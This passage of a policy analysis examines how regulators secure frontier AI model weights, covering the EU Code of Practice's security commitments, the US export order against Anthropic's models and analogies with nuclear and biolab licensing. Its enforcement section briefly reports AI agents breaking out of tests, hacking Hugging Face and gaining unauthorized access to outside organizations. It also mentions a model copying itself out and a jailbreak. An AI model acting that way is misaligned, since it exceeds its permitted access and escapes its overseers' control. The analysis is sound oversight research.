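The final text still describes almost the same attackers, so in that respect the change is smaller than it looks. The larger loss is in the security measures. RAND's list for SL3 includes background checks on all employees and a limit of 20 people able to copy the weights. The code requires checks only on people who might get access to the weights or to the systems that control such access, and it calls for a limit on how many people have direct access but doesn't specify a number. A common level would also have made it easier for the AI Office to compare companies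 than it is when each writes its own goal.

The final chapter gives no reason for dropping the level. Some of the general principles in the third draft would support doing so, because they call for rules that match the size of the risk, keep up with technology and accept less burdensome methods that work equally well. RAND had also warned that its benchmarks were not a compliance regime. But the same principles call for measures specific enough that developers know how to meet them, which favors a stated level, and the words "or equivalent" already allowed other methods. The drafters also cut the commitments on systemic risk from 16 to 10, so they may have dropped the level just to simplify the text.

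### When does the duty stop?

Commitment 6 requires a developer to protect a model until it either publishes the weights for anyone to download or securely deletes them. Taking the model off the market does not end the duty, which is sensible because the weights are still worth stealing.

A model is also exempt if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights are publicly available, presumably because a thief would gain little from stealing a model when a better one is free. This is a good argument when the concern is misuse, but a weaker one when the concern is theft of know-how, because an old model's weights can reveal training methods that the company still uses.

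The code does not explain how to compare two models with different strengths. For example, an open model might be better at programming while a company's closed model is better at biology. The closed model should stay protected because it could still help someone build a weapon, but the code does not require a separate comparison for each dangerous ability. Commitment 6 also does not require the AI Office to agree before a company treats a model as exempt.

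The exemption also makes one company's duties depend on what other companies publish. If a competitor releases the weights of a very strong model, several developers may be free to drop protections the same day. A leak might have the same effect, since the exemption refers to publicly available weights, whether or not their owner chose to release them.

This exemption affects a leading developer's model-specific controls more than its firm-wide ones. Suppose the developer launches a stronger model every six months, and an open model overtakes each one ten months after launch (an invented figure). Each model eventually becomes exempt, but by then at least one newer model needs protection. The developer can relax the controls on the old weights, but it must still run a secure login system.

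### The measures in Appendix 4

Appendix 4 contains 25 security objectives in five parts, each with at least one measure for achieving it. A developer may replace a measure with another that achieves the same objective. The table sorts them into firm-wide and model-specific controls.

| Part of the appendix | Firm-wide | Possible for one model |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1 General security | **4:** login rules and separate guest networks; email filtering; rules on removable drives; software updates | **0** |
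| 4.2 Protecting the weights | **1:** limits on entry to data centers and other sensitive sites | **5:** a register of every copy; alerts about copying to unmanaged devices; encryption; decryption only into temporary memory; chips that shield weights during use |
| 4.3 Access through software | **0** | **4:** approved lists of people and programs; security review of the software; limits on output; fewer people with direct access |
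| 4.4 Insider threats | **2:** background checks; staff training | **2:** isolated environments for running models; checks for tampering with training data |
| 4.5 Assurance | **7:** outside reviews; simulated attacks; rewards for finding flaws; integrity tests of staff; a channel for reporting flaws; intrusion detection; a response team | **0** |

By this count, 14 of the 25 objectives are firm-wide. A few of these could instead count as model-specific, because a company could, for example, commission an outside review of one model's storage. Even so, a large part of what the code requires for a model's security is clearly about the company.

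The four general measures do not mention weights. A company has to keep its guests on a separate wireless network because an intruder who starts there might reach a server that holds a model. Email filtering protects the weights even less directly, by guarding against an attacker who could take over an employee's account after the employee opens an attachment. The code still includes both in a commitment about protecting models.

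The code's background checks cover contractors as well as employees. They also extend to people who manage access systems, even if they never open a weights file, which would include the administrator in the opening case. The code also calls for periodic "personnel integrity testing" to find out whether the insider protections work. It does not define the term, but a staged offer of money for confidential files would be one such test.

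The appendix lacks some parts of a full insider program. It does not require the company to repeat background checks after hiring, although Ding began stealing from Google three years after he joined. It also has no measures specifically for protecting know-how. Following the general measures will also make a company's source code and research documents safer, but nothing in the appendix covers what researchers discuss or remember.

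Parts 4.2 and 4.3 apply to "unreleased model parameters," but the code does not define "unreleased." The better reading is that weights remain unreleased until the public can download them, since that is when Commitment 6 ends. A company could argue instead that it has released any model that customers can use, but then the most specific protections would stop applying on the day a closed model went on sale, even though its weights were still secret.

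### How the measures reach the AI Office

The Model Report is the main channel. Measure 7.3 requires the developer to describe four things in it:

- the Security Goal
- all the security measures it has implemented
- how those measures meet the goal
- why any substitute for a listed measure works equally well

Measure 7.4 adds any available reports from outside security reviewers, as far as confidentiality allows. The regulator therefore learns from a document about one model how the company filters email and screens its staff.

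The arrangement seems odd, but it works reasonably well as long as the developer has a new model to report on. Repetition is not a serious problem, because the developer can refer to information it has already given the office. It can also write a single report for several models if the measures for one make no sense without the others. A shared login system and security team would be a good reason to do so.

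The timing of updates is a bigger weakness. A developer must update the reports on its most capable marketed models at least every six months, unless the model's abilities, behavior and uses have stayed the same. If the developer laid off half its security team but the model did not change, this rule would not require an update. The developer would have to update the report only if the cuts materially undermined its argument that the model's risks were acceptable, and it would be the first to judge whether they had.

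The code handles this case better through a second document, the Safety and Security Framework, which belongs to the company. The company must reassess its framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if its security measures are becoming materially less effective. The assessment covers how the company develops and uses its models now and how it expects to do so over the next year, and it must record any failures to follow the framework. Cuts to the security team would be a natural subject for such an assessment, even if every model stayed the same.

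The framework also helps with security measures that take a long time to build. It must state what security the company would need once a model reaches each level of risk, and estimate when the company will have a model above the highest level reached so far. With both, the AI Office can ask in advance whether the security will be ready. But the framework has to describe the measures only at a high level, while the Model Report must describe all of them.

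Commitment 8 drops the model-by-model form almost entirely. It requires the company to assign four responsibilities across the organization: overseeing how it handles systemic risk, managing that risk, supporting and monitoring the work, and assuring the board that the arrangements are adequate. The company must also provide enough people, money, information and computing power. One way to satisfy the commitment is to assign monitoring to an executive who does not also run research or product development. This resembles RAND's demand that security staff have power over commercial decisions but is milder because the executive does not need a veto.

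The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyzes Commitment 8 and links it to established practice in other safety-critical industries. It also gives companies a detailed checklist for assigning the four responsibilities, because this was where they most needed clarification.

Outside checking is the weakest part of the code's security rules. For tests of a model's abilities, the code normally requires independent evaluators, unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed or the developer has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. For the company's own security, it calls for independent validation only if "internal expertise is inadequate." A company that trusts its own security team can read this as permission to skip outside review, and its Model Report will then have none to include. The stricter requirement should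 apply to security, because a company's security is harder to check from outside than a model's abilities.

### Three models in one company

An example shows how these duties fit together. A developer that has signed the code has three models, Old, Current and Next. Old is still on sale, but an openly downloadable model now outperforms it. Current is the company's best product and stronger than any open model. Next is still in training but already stronger than Current. All three are capable enough to count as models with systemic risk under the Act.

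| | Old | Current | Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security under Commitment 6 | Exempt | Required | Required, with measures that can increase as the model improves |
| Model Report | Required, but there may be little security to describe | Required, with the full security description | Not until launch |
| Company framework | Covers it | Covers it | Covers it |

If Old went on sale before August 2025, the AI Office also has to wait until August 2027 to enforce the rules for it, according to Hill.

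The three models share a login system, an office network and a group of administrators. The company has to secure these because of Current and Next. This also protects Old, which the company has no separate duty to protect. The company may use a weaker key for Old or let more people open its weights, but it must screen Old's administrators if their accounts also control access to Next.

If an administrator steals Next, as in the opening case, the company will have lost a model that Commitment 6 covered, so it cannot claim that its duties applied only to Current. It would also have to report the theft to the AI Office within five days of learning that its model was involved, because the code treats the removal of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach. The code thus avoids the gap that would exist if a regulator's security conditions covered only the model on sale.

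However, the AI Office might have known little about Next before the theft. The Model Report for Current must describe in general terms how more advanced models may differ and any new security measures planned for them. The framework adds the estimated dates. Neither document has to describe where Next's weights are or who can copy them, and the company may never have to submit a Model Report on Next if it uses the model only internally.

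Now suppose that a competitor publishes a model stronger than Current but weaker than Next. Current becomes exempt, so the company can remove the separate key and the short access list that protected Current's weights. It still has to maintain the shared systems, because the firm-wide duties still attach to Next, an unreleased model that depends on those systems.

The reporting works less well after this change, although the company's actual duties to secure its email, staff and networks have hardly changed. Until now, the AI Office got a full description of the company's security from the report on Current. The duty to provide that description is tied to Commitment 6, which no longer covers Current, so the company could reasonably argue that it has nothing to update. Next has no report yet, so the office would have only the framework and an aging description, and would have to ask for anything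 more.

The change could also give intruders a new route to Next. To save money, the company might move Current to cheaper servers that get software updates more slowly. If those servers accept the same administrator accounts as Next's, an intruder could start there and work toward Next. The company's duty to protect Next should prevent this, but anyone who reviewed the models separately could easily miss the mistake, because each would appear to have the protection it needs.

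If the company then cancels Next and securely deletes its weights, no model remains under Commitment 6, and all 25 objectives lapse, including background checks and intrusion monitoring. The company would probably keep most of these measures to protect its customers and trade secrets. But if it dismantled them and later began training another frontier model, it would need them again from the start, and a security team takes months to rebuild. Following the code is not conclusive proof of compliance, so the AI Office could still ask whether the remaining models have adequate protection under Article 55. It would have a weaker case, though, against a company that had relied on the code's exemption.

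### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026), it can demand documents, get access to models for evaluation, require companies to reduce risks and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For any company with turnover above €500 million, the 3% figure is higher, so the maximum fine depends on the company's size even if the offense concerns one small model.

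The office prefers to start with informal compliance dialogues and to use its powers when those are not enough. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it sent its first formal requests on August 24 and asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions about Article 55. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said the security questions were about how companies stop people or AI from stealing a model. She did not name the companies. They must answer, and a company that ignores a repeated request risks a fine.

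The Commission's later questions followed a series of incidents in which AI agents broke out of tests. An OpenAI agent hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes a Euronews report. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that by late November the Commission had asked both companies for more information, including how they had changed their security practices. These incidents did not involve stolen weights, but they are relevant to the code's insider rules, which require isolated environments partly because a model might try to copy itself out of the company.

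They also exposed doubt about the office's powers over models like Next. The Commission says that a provider's duties run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement," but lawyers are less sure that the office can use all its powers that early. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the researcher Gianmarco Gori describes the AI Act as product legislation, built around placing something on the market, and says there is no clear consensus on how the powers apply to models still in testing. For example, an order to withdraw Next from the market would have no effect if the company had never placed it there.

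The office can avoid part of this problem when the company has another model on sale. It can request information about the login system because that system protects Current, and the answer will also apply to Next. An order to improve the system would protect both models. The doubt matters more for controls that exist only for Next, such as its separate training cluster, and for a company with no other covered model.

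Sanctions aimed at a product have another limit. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that companies can respond to a restriction by saying they have shut one model down and switched to another. Switching models won't fix a fault in the company's staff vetting. A fine or an order to fix the vetting would work better, and the Act allows both.

It is uncertain how well the office can check what companies tell it. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The powers the Commission lists include access to models, but not visits to data centers or interviews with employees. An open letter summarized by Uuk complains that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. It urges EU leaders to ensure full enforcement, from information requests up to evaluations, removal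 from the market and fines. It also calls for the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims, for example about computing power and test results. Staff vetting and access controls need verification at least as much, which would take security inspectors as well as model testers.

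## What happened when US rules reached for security through single models?

The EU's AI Office has so far used its new powers mainly to question companies. In the United States, a June 2026 letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off two models for all customers worldwide. The letter imposed an export control and was not written to prevent weight theft. But it shows what can happen when an order covers two named models at a company whose staff and login systems serve all its models.

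### Eighteen days in June

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use. The same day, it released Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 past its safeguards. The model identified a number of software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

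Accounts of the next few days differ. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an administration official said the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story carried by the Miami Herald, quoted a person close to the company as saying that Anthropic had tested Fable 5 with the government and received its approval. Both accounts could be true if officials approved the launch and then changed their minds after Amazon's report.

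Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12. The letter required Anthropic to get a license before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located," according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story. It threatened criminal and civil penalties. Reuters reported that the stated reason was a risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models.

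Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the order also covered its own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone, including the Americans whom the letter did not restrict. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) puts the time Anthropic had to comply at roughly 90 minutes. (The law firm represented a customer that sued over the order.)

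Lutnick eased the controls in a second letter on June 26 and withdrew them on June 30.

| Period in 2026 | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 12 to 26 | License needed for every foreign person; off for everyone | License needed for every foreign person; off for everyone |
| June 26 to 30 | No license needed for listed institutions, their foreign staff or Anthropic's foreign staff | License still needed; still off |
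| From June 30 | No license needed | No license needed; back on sale July 1 |

The list attached to the second letter contained more than 100 US institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). To get Fable 5 back, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. The classifier stopped Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic still thought the government had overreacted, because every other model it tested could write the same exploit demonstration.

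### How sharing inside the country becomes an export

The letter applied inside Anthropic's own offices because of the "deemed export" rule. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the export rules for civilian goods that also have military uses. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), a company exports something when it sends it abroad or when it releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. That release counts as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If a German engineer on a work visa opens a controlled design file in San Francisco, the company has exported the design to Germany.

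US citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign persons. The rule therefore treats two engineers from the same foreign city differently if one has a green card and the other is still waiting for one.

Lawyers doubted that the rule covers people who only use a model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that a customer sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the weights, the architecture or the source code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release of it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, treated remote use of cloud software as outside the export rules. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the rules to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

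The government's best answer is that access to a model gives away some of the technology inside it through distillation, in which someone asks the model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. But the *Harvard Law Review* essay notes that the deemed-export rule exempts object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can work backward from it to the source code. No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, a software company, sued on June 23 and dropped the case after Commerce lifted the controls, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

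The law is much clearer for weights. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) calls them the cleanest fit for export control because they are the technology itself. They also stay on the servers that run the model, so a control limited to weights would mainly affect foreign employees who work with them and would not affect ordinary customers. The version of this control with the firmest legal basis therefore nominally covers a model but in practice regulates the developer's staff.

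The rule protects poorly against insiders. If the administrator in the opening case were a US citizen, the company would need no license to give that person an account that reaches every model, but it would need one for a foreign researcher with a spotless record. Rozenshtein also warned that such a control could bar some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

Defense contractors and chipmakers have found a more useful way to handle deemed exports. They write technology control plans, which set out who may see controlled technology and under what conditions. BIS guidance lists what the agency looks for in a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. Just Security recommends the same approach for AI companies and notes that BIS can make a plan's safeguards a condition of a license.

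Deemed-export licensing bears on the claim that model approval cannot express firm-wide duties. A deemed-export license is even narrower than a model approval, since each application covers one foreign person, but BIS can use it to require safeguards across a company. Its weakness is the paperwork. If 300 foreign employees needed a controlled model (an invented figure), the company would have to file 300 applications and keep each person away from the model until BIS decided on that person's application. A plan that confines controlled material to a few roles would require considerably fewer applications.

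### Two named models and a shared company

The June order required Anthropic to separate people by nationality, which it could not do with its existing customer accounts. To comply without an outage, the company would have needed a system for checking nationality in place before the letter came. That system would almost certainly have been firm-wide, because customers normally use one account for several models. So although the order named two models, how much disruption it caused depended on whether Anthropic had already built such a system for all of them.

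Employees should have been easier to sort than customers, since US employers must check that new hires may legally work. But separating out foreign employees would have done little for security. Anthropic said that access to its other models was unaffected. As far as the public record shows, a foreign researcher who lost access to Mythos 5 on June 12 could still work with older models or on the next one. If the government was worried about theft by that researcher, the restriction covered only one of the possible targets.

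The second letter also shows the trouble with regulating models by product name. From June 26 to June 30, Anthropic's foreign employees could use Mythos 5 without a license, while the restrictions stayed on Fable 5, the version with more safeguards. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the exemption and notes that it did not cover Fable 5. This made some sense if the worry was a public product that strangers could jailbreak. But it makes no sense for an employee who can open the weights, because both products run on the same underlying model.

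Still, the order was effective in ways that a duty on the company might not have been. Anthropic complied within hours, and the government got commitments from the company as well as a repaired product. According to Spencer Fane, Lutnick's letter of June 30 listed three: to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for current and future model releases, and to report malicious activity. At least the second applies beyond the two named models. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the license requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments.

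This supports the case for approval conditions, because a regulator that can take a valuable product off the market can get company-wide promises in exchange for allowing it back. But the bargain was loose. Anthropic's published commitments cover early government access, jailbreaks, joint research and shared standards, and none of them mentions insiders or weight theft. Lutnick's letter set no criteria for reimposing the controls, and the exact terms remain secret. The phrase "detect and address security risks" is too vague for an inspector to use in deciding whether a company has too many administrators.

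The threat behind the bargain will probably outlast these two models. In July, BIS chief Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that AI companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models, S&P Global (2026) reported. Kessler also said BIS had sent the June 12 letter without a review by other departments and did not need one. A tool this quick is useful in an emergency but badly suited to work such as staff vetting, where a company needs to know the requirement months ahead.

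None of this tests whether a model-level order can prevent theft. A jailbreak triggered the order, and nobody alleged that weights had left Anthropic. The new classifier that satisfied the government protected against misuse by customers, but it did nothing to secure the weights. It would not have helped against a thief either, because it is not part of the weights.

Officials and lawmakers treated the two problems separately at the time. In the week of the letter, Senator Jim Banks asked the administration to consider how to protect model weights from theft by China and others, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026). On June 18, four House members sent Lutnick twelve questions, published by Rep. Liccardo's office as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked about his legal authority, the evidence,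 and whether other models had the same abilities, but not how Anthropic guarded the weights. IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, judged that the order applied to foreign nationals mostly because export control was the only legal tool immediately available.

### Security before training: SB 1047

Two earlier US rules directly addressed the security of weights. California's SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, passed the legislature in August 2024. It applied mainly to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer had to have "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" against unauthorized access, misuse and unsafe modification. The protections had to suit the model's risks, including those from advanced persistent threats, which are skilled, patient attackers who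 often work for states.

The timing was the bill's best feature. The company had to meet this duty before it saved the first copy of the weights, whereas a condition on release applies only after the weights exist. The duty would therefore have covered even a model that the company never sold. The duty also shows that a rule triggered by one model can affect the whole firm, because "administrative" protections include vetting staff and limiting who gets an administrator account. That is fairly strong evidence against the most literal version of the claim that such rules cannot express firm-wide duties.

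The bill did not define what was reasonable, although it required a written safety and security protocol for each covered model and, from 2026, a yearly outside audit. Developers would have had to report the theft of a covered model's weights within 72 hours. But the attorney general could have sued only if a violation had caused harm or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, so a lucky company with careless access controls might have faced no penalty.

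SB 1047 also had a weakness common to all rules triggered by a model. It did not cover a developer's smaller models, even if they used the same login system as the covered one. Good protection for the covered model would usually have protected the smaller ones too, so the gap would have mattered most for a company with no covered model at all.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected that it selected models by their size and cost, which could miss smaller, specialized models that were just as dangerous and give the public a false sense of security. Because he objected to how the bill selected models and not to its security clause, the veto is little evidence of whether a similar clause would have worked or would pass on its own.

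### Security as the price of chips: the AI Diffusion Rule

BIS took a different approach in January 2025. Its AI Diffusion Rule put the weights of some models on the export control list for the first time. The rule covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. It left out published weights and closed models weaker than the best published one, much as the EU code now does.

The same rule limited exports of advanced AI chips. Data-center operators could get approval to receive large numbers of chips without a license for each shipment, and in return they had to meet security terms covering their computer systems, buildings and staff. These terms applied to an operator and its sites, so if three developers kept models in an approved data center, its guards and background checks would protect all three developers' models.

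The rule used an item-based control for weights and company-based conditions for the places that might host them. This combination was sensible because it put the duties on whoever ran the shared systems. But export law limited its reach. Storing weights on servers in the United States is not an export, so a developer could keep its best model there under whatever security it liked. The rule therefore offered much more protection for copies in foreign data centers than for the copy that an administrator in San Francisco could reach.

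No company ever had to comply with most of the rule, because BIS announced in May 2025, two days before the main compliance date, that it was rescinding it. Mayer Brown describes the rule's current status as a policy of non-enforcement, while the *Harvard Law Review* essay says BIS rescinded it. Either way, the government gave up its list entry for weights. When it wanted to control Anthropic's models a year later, it had to rely on emergency powers and a provision about foreign military intelligence.

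### What would the new reviews check?

Several current proposals would have the government examine models before release, unlike the FRONTIER Act and the state laws in force, which put duties on the developer.

**Executive Order 14409**, which President Trump signed ten days before the letter to Anthropic, creates a voluntary process through which developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who also get it early. Officials use classified tests to decide which models the process covers. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes the order's purpose as a partnership to find and fix software vulnerabilities. It therefore mainly addresses the security of other organizations' systems, which a capable model could help attackers break into. Because the process is voluntary, it places no security duty on the developer.

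Early access also gives more people a way to reach an unreleased model. According to Steptoe, the order emphasizes protecting intellectual property, and Wilson Sonsini (2026) advises developers to check what safeguards will apply during early access. That is hard while the White House keeps its testing framework secret. In October, Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unclear even which models the framework covers and who may see it.

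National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, from June 2026, gets closer to firm-wide security. It told the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to help willing AI companies secure their most advanced models, including by assisting with staff vetting. Better vetting would help protect every model those employees can access. But a company that most needs the help can decline it, and the government has no approval it could withhold in response.

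The **Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act**, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would make review mandatory. Legisletter's *S. 2938* summarizes it as an Energy Department testing program for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, with fines of at least $1 million a day for developers that don't comply. The tests would check for dangerous behavior. The department could ask for the code, training data and weights, but the bill sets no standard for how well the developer must guard them.

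If the department kept a copy of the weights, a thief could attack whichever copy was less well guarded. Reviewers could avoid most of this risk by testing the model on the developer's own servers. While on site, they could also look at the access controls, but the bill would have to require this.

A July 2026 bill text from the Office of Sen. Warner (2026) would provide for testing before public release. It defines a frontier model by what it can do and includes models that someone could modify to perform well at tasks that seriously threaten national security or public safety. Under this definition, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would presumably count as equally dangerous, since removing the safeguards from one produces something close to the other. This improves on regulating by product name, but the testing is still tied to public release, so it has the same timing problem as any release approval.

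The Senate negotiators' draft could go further, because it combines a power to block models with a duty of care on developers. Stan reports that companies would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks and could challenge a blocked release in federal court. If a stolen model could cause a catastrophe, a court might well read that duty to include guarding the weights. That reading depends on how the drafters define the risks, and nobody had published the text by mid-September.

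The **American AI Security Act**, introduced on September 18, 2026, would make a review by the National Security Agency (NSA) mandatory, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026). The NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, is a promising choice because it knows much more than a model-testing laboratory about how states steal secrets. But most of that knowledge would be wasted if its reviewers only queried the model. To judge whether a spy could steal the weights, they would have to inspect the company's network, suppliers and staff vetting.

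A separate proposal, the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act from Senators Todd Young and Mark Kelly, would give such reviewers something to inspect against. It would have the NSA's AI Security Center write a playbook for protecting AI systems from foreign threats. SC Media's *Bill to require development of federal AI security playbook* says the playbook is expected to cover theft of weights and insider threats. Companies could ignore the playbook, since it would only be advice. But if Congress also made the NSA review mandatory and told reviewers to use the playbook, a finding that a company had too many administrators would apply to every model those administrators could reach, whichever model had prompted the review.

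## How do nuclear, pathogen, defense and drug regulators divide site from product?

An NSA review of an AI developer's security would be new, but US agencies have inspected other dangerous industries for decades. Nuclear plants, pathogen laboratories and defense contractors need a license or clearance that covers a site or an organization and carries security duties. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves drugs one at a time, but it also inspects the factories, and a bad factory can delay every drug that depends on it.

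| Industry | What the government approves | Who vets staff | Who inspects | What a serious failure can cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Each plant | The plant's owner, using FBI records | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Fines; a shutdown order |
| Dangerous pathogens | An institution at one location, for listed agents | The government, plus the institution for the most dangerous agents | Health and agriculture departments | Fines; loss of registration |
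| Defense contracting | A company's eligibility for classified work | The government | Mainly the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency | Loss of classified work |
| Drugs | One drug at a time, from named plants | The manufacturer, mainly for qualifications | FDA | Delayed approvals; import bans; seizures |

### Reactor designs and power plants

A reactor design is the closest thing in nuclear power to an AI model. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can certify a standard design once, and companies can then build it at several sites. Each plant still needs its own license, which carries the duties to guard the plant and vet its staff.

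Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for physical protection of licensed activities in nuclear power reactors*, the company must write security plans for the site, get the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's approval and put the protections in place before any fuel arrives. These protections must withstand a "design basis threat," an attacker the commission defines. Under the EU code, each AI developer instead writes its own Security Goal.

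The company must also run an insider mitigation program, which checks that people are trustworthy before they can enter protected areas without an escort and keeps checking afterwards. The program uses background checks, drug and alcohol testing, computer security and physical barriers.

Before admitting anyone, a nuclear plant must check shared industry lists to confirm that no other licensed site is currently refusing that person access. AI developers have no publicly known equivalent, so one company could unknowingly hire an engineer whom another had dismissed for copying files. But one mistaken entry in a shared list could keep someone out of the whole industry.

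The commission approves the security plans but not the detailed procedures under them, though it can inspect those procedures at any time. A plant can therefore change how it hands out keys without waiting for the commission's approval.

A safer design can reduce the security required at the site. A rule proposed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) would exempt a plant from most physical protection requirements if its owner could show that no attacker within the design basis threat could cause a serious radioactive release, even with no guards or operators to intervene. The owner would still have to meet applicable rules on computer security and staff access, but some staff reliability requirements would be relaxed. The AI equivalent would be hardware so resistant to copying that the company could safely relax some of its other controls.

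Resident inspectors watch day-to-day security at nuclear plants, and some people now propose the same arrangement for AI companies. Specialists from regional offices also examine samples of each plant's work, and mock attackers test the whole defense, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026).

Fines for security failures can be small. After a video showed guards asleep at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania in 2007, the commission fined the owner $65,000. At an assumed price of $40 per megawatt-hour, a one-gigawatt reactor brings in about $960,000 a day, so the authority to shut a plant down is a much stronger threat than a fine of that size.

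### Laboratories must comply even with an empty freezer

Select agents are pathogens and toxins that the government considers a severe threat, such as anthrax, Ebola and ricin. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Select Agents and Toxins*, an institution needs a certificate of registration to hold them. The certificate covers one location, specific agents and specific activities, and lasts at most three years. It combines a license for the institution with a list of products.

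The institution must follow the rules for every agent on its certificate "regardless of whether the entity is in actual possession" of it. A laboratory that has used up its anthrax must still maintain its security until it gives up its registration or takes anthrax off its certificate. Under the EU code, by contrast, a developer's security commitments can lapse when its last covered model becomes exempt or when it deletes the weights.

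Nobody may have access to a select agent without federal approval, which follows a Justice Department risk assessment. Under the rule, people have access if they have "the ability to gain possession" of an agent, even if they never touch it. In an AI law, the same wording would cover the administrator in the opening case, who could open every model's weights but had no need to. Anyone denied approval can appeal within 180 days.

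The institution must also have a written security plan based on the risks at its site. The plan has to cover lost passwords, software updates and changes to access when staff leave or change roles. An institution may replace some of the listed measures with others that are at least as secure.

Institutions that hold the most dangerous agents, called Tier 1, have extra duties. They must assess whether people are suitable before giving them access, monitor them afterwards, and hold yearly briefings on insider threats. They must also give staff a way to report problems with their own or a colleague's reliability. For smallpox, anyone with unescorted access needs a Top Secret clearance. As with RAND's levels, the amount of security required depends on the agent, and the institution must provide it.

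The government must separately approve some experiments, such as certain attempts to make a pathogen resistant to drugs. If an institution breaks the rules, the government can revoke its whole registration as well as permission for the experiment, which is a stronger penalty than canceling the experiment alone.

Officials can inspect without notice. If they suspend a registration, the institution must immediately stop using the affected agents, secure them and follow instructions for disposing of them. This matters for AI because taking a model off the market leaves its weights on the company's servers. An order that suspends a model should also require the company to keep guarding the weights.

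### A clearance for the company

The defense system comes closest to licensing a whole firm. Under 32 CFR Part 117, the federal rule for contractors that handle classified information, a company needs a facility clearance before it can receive such information. Officials assess the company as well as its building. They examine who owns the company, whether foreign interests could influence it and whether its most senior manager can hold a personal clearance. One facility clearance can support many classified contracts.

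The company must appoint a senior official to run an insider threat program, which gathers and reports signs that someone with access might do harm. Companies in the same corporate group can share one program. The government decides which employees get personal clearances and keeps checking them afterwards, whereas a nuclear plant's owner decides for itself who gets access.

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency reviews most contractors. Contractors must also inspect themselves every year, and the senior manager must certify in writing that they did so. If the agency finds serious weaknesses, it can invalidate a company's clearance, which normally prevents the company from getting new classified work until it fixes them. The agency can also revoke the clearance, which could ruin a firm that depends on classified contracts.

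Several regulators can rely on this one system. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, proposes to remove its duplicate requirements for licensees that handle classified information and refer those licensees to Part 117 instead. But Part 117 protects only classified information, so an AI developer with a facility clearance would have no duty under it to guard model weights that the government had not classified.

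### Drug approval and the factory

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation as a system in which a firm must test a product before going further, and a regulator uses the results to decide whether it may. They write that drug regulation governs "the molecule even more than the firm." Drugs are therefore a good test of whether product approval can reach a company's general practices.

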